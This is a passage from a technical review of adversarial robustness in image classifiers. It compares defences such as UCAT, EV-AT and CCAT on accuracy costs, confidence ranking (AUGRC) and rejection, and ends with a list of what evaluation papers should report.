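| Good accuracy and ECE on both | The defence works against the attack tested. | Stronger attacks, attacks on confidence, and robust accuracy after rescaling |

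Undefended CLIP is an extreme example of a model that does well only on clean inputs. Across the 16 data sets, AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of only 1/255 lowered its average accuracy from 64.5% to 0.5%. On most of the data sets, its predictions also became more confident under attack, so a user could not have spotted the errors by looking for low confidence.

A stronger attack can also reveal differences between defences that seemed equal. Lu and colleagues compared their method, UCAT, with an earlier one, PMG-AFT. UCAT trains CLIP to keep its class scores for an attacked image close to those for the clean original, in both overall size and relative order.

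| Defence for CLIP | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT | 53.7% | 31.6% | 17.9% |
| UCAT | 54.2% | 32.2% | 30.6% |

The two are within a point of each other on clean images and under projected gradient descent (PGD), but nearly 13 points apart under AutoAttack. UCAT's average also obscures a failure on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. UCAT classified only 2.3% of the attacked images there correctly, compared with about 11% for several rivals.

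### The accuracy a defence costs

An evaluator also needs to know how much a defence reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel's comparison with undefended networks, given earlier for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, also covers three other tests. The last column leaves out the models for which he had to use a related architecture.

| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to undefended model | Gap, exact matches only |
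|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

The CIFAR-100 gap of 17.5 points is probably too large. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, at 75.13%, 20.21 points below its undefended counterpart, which implies that the counterpart scores 95.34%. He uses the same figure for that architecture on CIFAR-10, while a similar undefended network scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so he seems to have used the CIFAR-10 score by mistake. The 14.0-point gap from exact matches is more reliable, though it covers only ten models.

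Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an undefended model has clean accuracy A and gets every attacked input wrong, while a defended one has clean accuracy a and robust accuracy r. If a share s of the inputs is attacked, the defended model makes fewer mistakes in total when

$$\frac{s}{1-s} > \frac{A-a}{r}$$

For the average CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ limit, the right-hand side is 7.6/53.4, or 0.14, so attacks would have to make up about 12% of inputs. For the Peng model, the threshold is about 3%, assuming its undefended counterpart is 95.3% accurate.

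This calculation counts every mistake equally, but attackers tend to choose the inputs where a mistake benefits them most. If a mistake on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as one on an ordinary input, the threshold for the average CIFAR-10 model falls to about 1.4%.

Among published defences, greater robustness doesn't always come with lower clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ limit average 93.7% accuracy on clean images, six points above the average for all 98 models. This is still nearly six points below the best undefended model.

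### When robust accuracy rises but ranking gets worse

A defence can raise robust accuracy while making the model's confidence a worse predictor of its mistakes. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) trained six existing defences and one of their own under the same conditions, with four ways of varying the training images and three random seeds. Their main measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. It is the share of all predictions that the system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all coverage levels, so lower is better.

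AUGRC combines accuracy with ranking. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen prediction is wrong and has higher confidence than another randomly chosen one. With accuracy a, both predictions are wrong with probability $(1-a)^2$, and in half of those cases the first has the higher confidence. With probability $a(1-a)$ the first is wrong and the second right, and the wrong one has higher confidence with probability 1 − AUC. This gives

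$$\text{AUGRC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2 + a(1-a)(1-\text{AUC})$$

AUGRC can therefore improve because accuracy rises, even if ranking gets worse. Solving for the AUC separates the two effects. The table covers three of the methods with basic image variation. Its AUCs are calculated from published averages, so they are approximate.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, AutoAttack | AUC, clean | AUC, AutoAttack |
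|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 2.8% | 12.3% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 3.5% | 11.3% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 2.2% | 10.7% | 0.86 | 0.97 |

IKL-AT penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked versions of an image. Compared with standard adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points and improved AUGRC under attack, but its ranking was worse on both clean and attacked inputs. Averaged over those inputs and all four kinds of image variation, it had higher accuracy than standard training (69.9% against 68.1%) but a slightly worse AUGRC (8.0% against 7.9%).

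Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training (EV-AT). The network assigns each class a non-negative amount of evidence. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities. With three classes, evidence of 8, 0 and 0 gives a confidence of 9/11, or 0.82, while evidence of 80, 0 and 0 gives 0.98. With no evidence, each class gets one third. During training, an attack searches for the change to the image that most distorts the evidence, whether or not the predicted class changes, and the loss penalises this distortion.

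EV-AT had the best average accuracy (71.8%) and AUGRC (6.5%) of the seven methods. In the table, its confidence scores rank correct predictions above wrong ones about as well as those of standard adversarial training, so its lower AUGRC comes from making fewer mistakes. IKL-AT's higher robust accuracy came with worse ranking, which EV-AT mostly avoided.

Part of EV-AT's lead depends on weight perturbation, an existing technique that also disturbs the network's parameters during training. With one kind of image variation, removing weight perturbation lowered EV-AT's average accuracy from 71.5% to 68.5% and raised its AUGRC from 6.7% to 8.2%. In the same setting, TRADES-AWP, an older method that uses weight perturbation, had an accuracy of 68.5% and an AUGRC of 8.5%. The tests cover only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they measure ranking instead of calibration, so a user might still need to rescale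 the confidences.

A classifier with a high AUC can also make too many confident mistakes for practical use. With the same kind of image variation, TRADES-AWP was right on 52% of attacked images, and its results imply an AUC of about 0.93. A user who wanted at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong could accept its answers on only 26% of the attacked images, compared with 55% if its ranking had been perfect.

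### Defences that reject inputs

If a system rejects inputs when its confidence is low, an attacker has to make it give a wrong answer with high confidence, and a fair test has to search for such errors. *FADER* (2020) warns that an attack designed without rejection in mind may produce inputs that the system rejects, which makes the defence look much harder to evade than it is.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, built a defence around rejection and tested it this way. Their method, CCAT, teaches the network to be confident on clean images and uncertain on attacked ones. Half of each training batch is clean. For the other half, an attack raises the confidence in a wrong class, and the network learns a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all classes. The weight on the correct label is

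$$\lambda = \left(1 - \frac{\text{size of the change}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{10}$$

where ε is the perturbation limit. With ten classes, an unchanged image has a target of 1 for its true class. The target falls to 0.41 for a change a tenth of the limit in size, and to almost exactly 0.10 at half the limit. The hope is that the network will also be uncertain about larger or different changes that it never met in training.

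The name can mislead, because "calibration" here doesn't mean that confidence matches accuracy. A classifier that still labels a slightly altered cat photograph "cat", but with a confidence of 0.10, is right but badly underconfident.

Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the model rejects at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly. They then measured robust error after rejection, which is the number of test images for which an attacker could get a wrong answer accepted, as a share of those the attacker could get the model to accept at all. The table gives their error rates on CIFAR-10. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 is slightly below the usual 8/255, and the ℓ0 attack may change ten pixels by any amount.

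| Training | Clean, all | Clean, accepted | ℓ∞ 0.03 | ℓ∞ 0.06 | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 7.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.7% |
| Adversarial, half clean images | 16.6% | 15.5% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| CCAT | 10.1% | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 23.0% |
| TRADES, larger network | 15.2% | 13.2% | 43.5% | 81.0% | 70.9% | 36.9% |

All the defended models trained only on ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 0.03. Against those attacks, CCAT did slightly worse than adversarial training and much worse than TRADES, which used a larger network. At twice the limit, CCAT failed on nearly everything. Its advantages are on clean images and against kinds of attack that none of the models had trained on.

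On clean images, CCAT's confidence also separates mistakes from correct answers better than the adversarially trained model's does. Out of 1,000 images, CCAT misclassifies about 101 and rejects roughly 37 of those, along with about nine correct answers. The adversarially trained model misclassifies 166 and rejects only about 15 of those, along with the same number of correct answers.

Exposing CCAT's weaknesses takes an unusually thorough attack. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 starts in total and kept the worst result for each image, which gave a robust error of 39.1%. The best single attack reached only 23.6%, and the next best 13.7%. Against the adversarially trained model, a single attack reached 52.1%, close to the worst case of 56.0%. Running only one attack on each model would therefore have greatly exaggerated CCAT's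 lead.

Rejections also do harm that the error rate doesn't measure. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 inputs, and a model rejects 600, answers 300 correctly and gets 100 wrong. The error rate among accepted inputs is 25%, but only 30% of all the inputs got a correct answer. An attacker could also swamp the reviewers with rejected inputs without causing any wrong answers. CCAT may be especially vulnerable to this because it learns to be uncertain after small changes. The 1% limit covers only clean images, so a user also needs to know how many correct answers an attacker can push below the threshold.

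### What a paper should report

Bunzel asks papers to report the accuracy gap to an undefended model as standard. A reader who has to judge calibration as well needs at least the following:

- clean accuracy for the defended model and for the same architecture without the defence
- robust accuracy, with the attack and limit named, and the lowest value found after rescaling the logits
- mean confidence and ECE, separately for clean and attacked inputs, with the number and type of bins
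- the same calibration figures after fitting a temperature on held-out clean inputs
- log loss or the Brier score over all classes, for both kinds of input
- a risk–coverage curve or AUC for both kinds of input, including an attack that aims for confident mistakes
- for any defence that rejects inputs, the share it rejects on clean inputs and under attack

A short script can compute the calibration figures, proper scores and ranking measures from the saved logits and true labels for the clean and attacked test inputs. Only the undefended model, the rescaled attack and the attacks on confidence and rejection need new runs.
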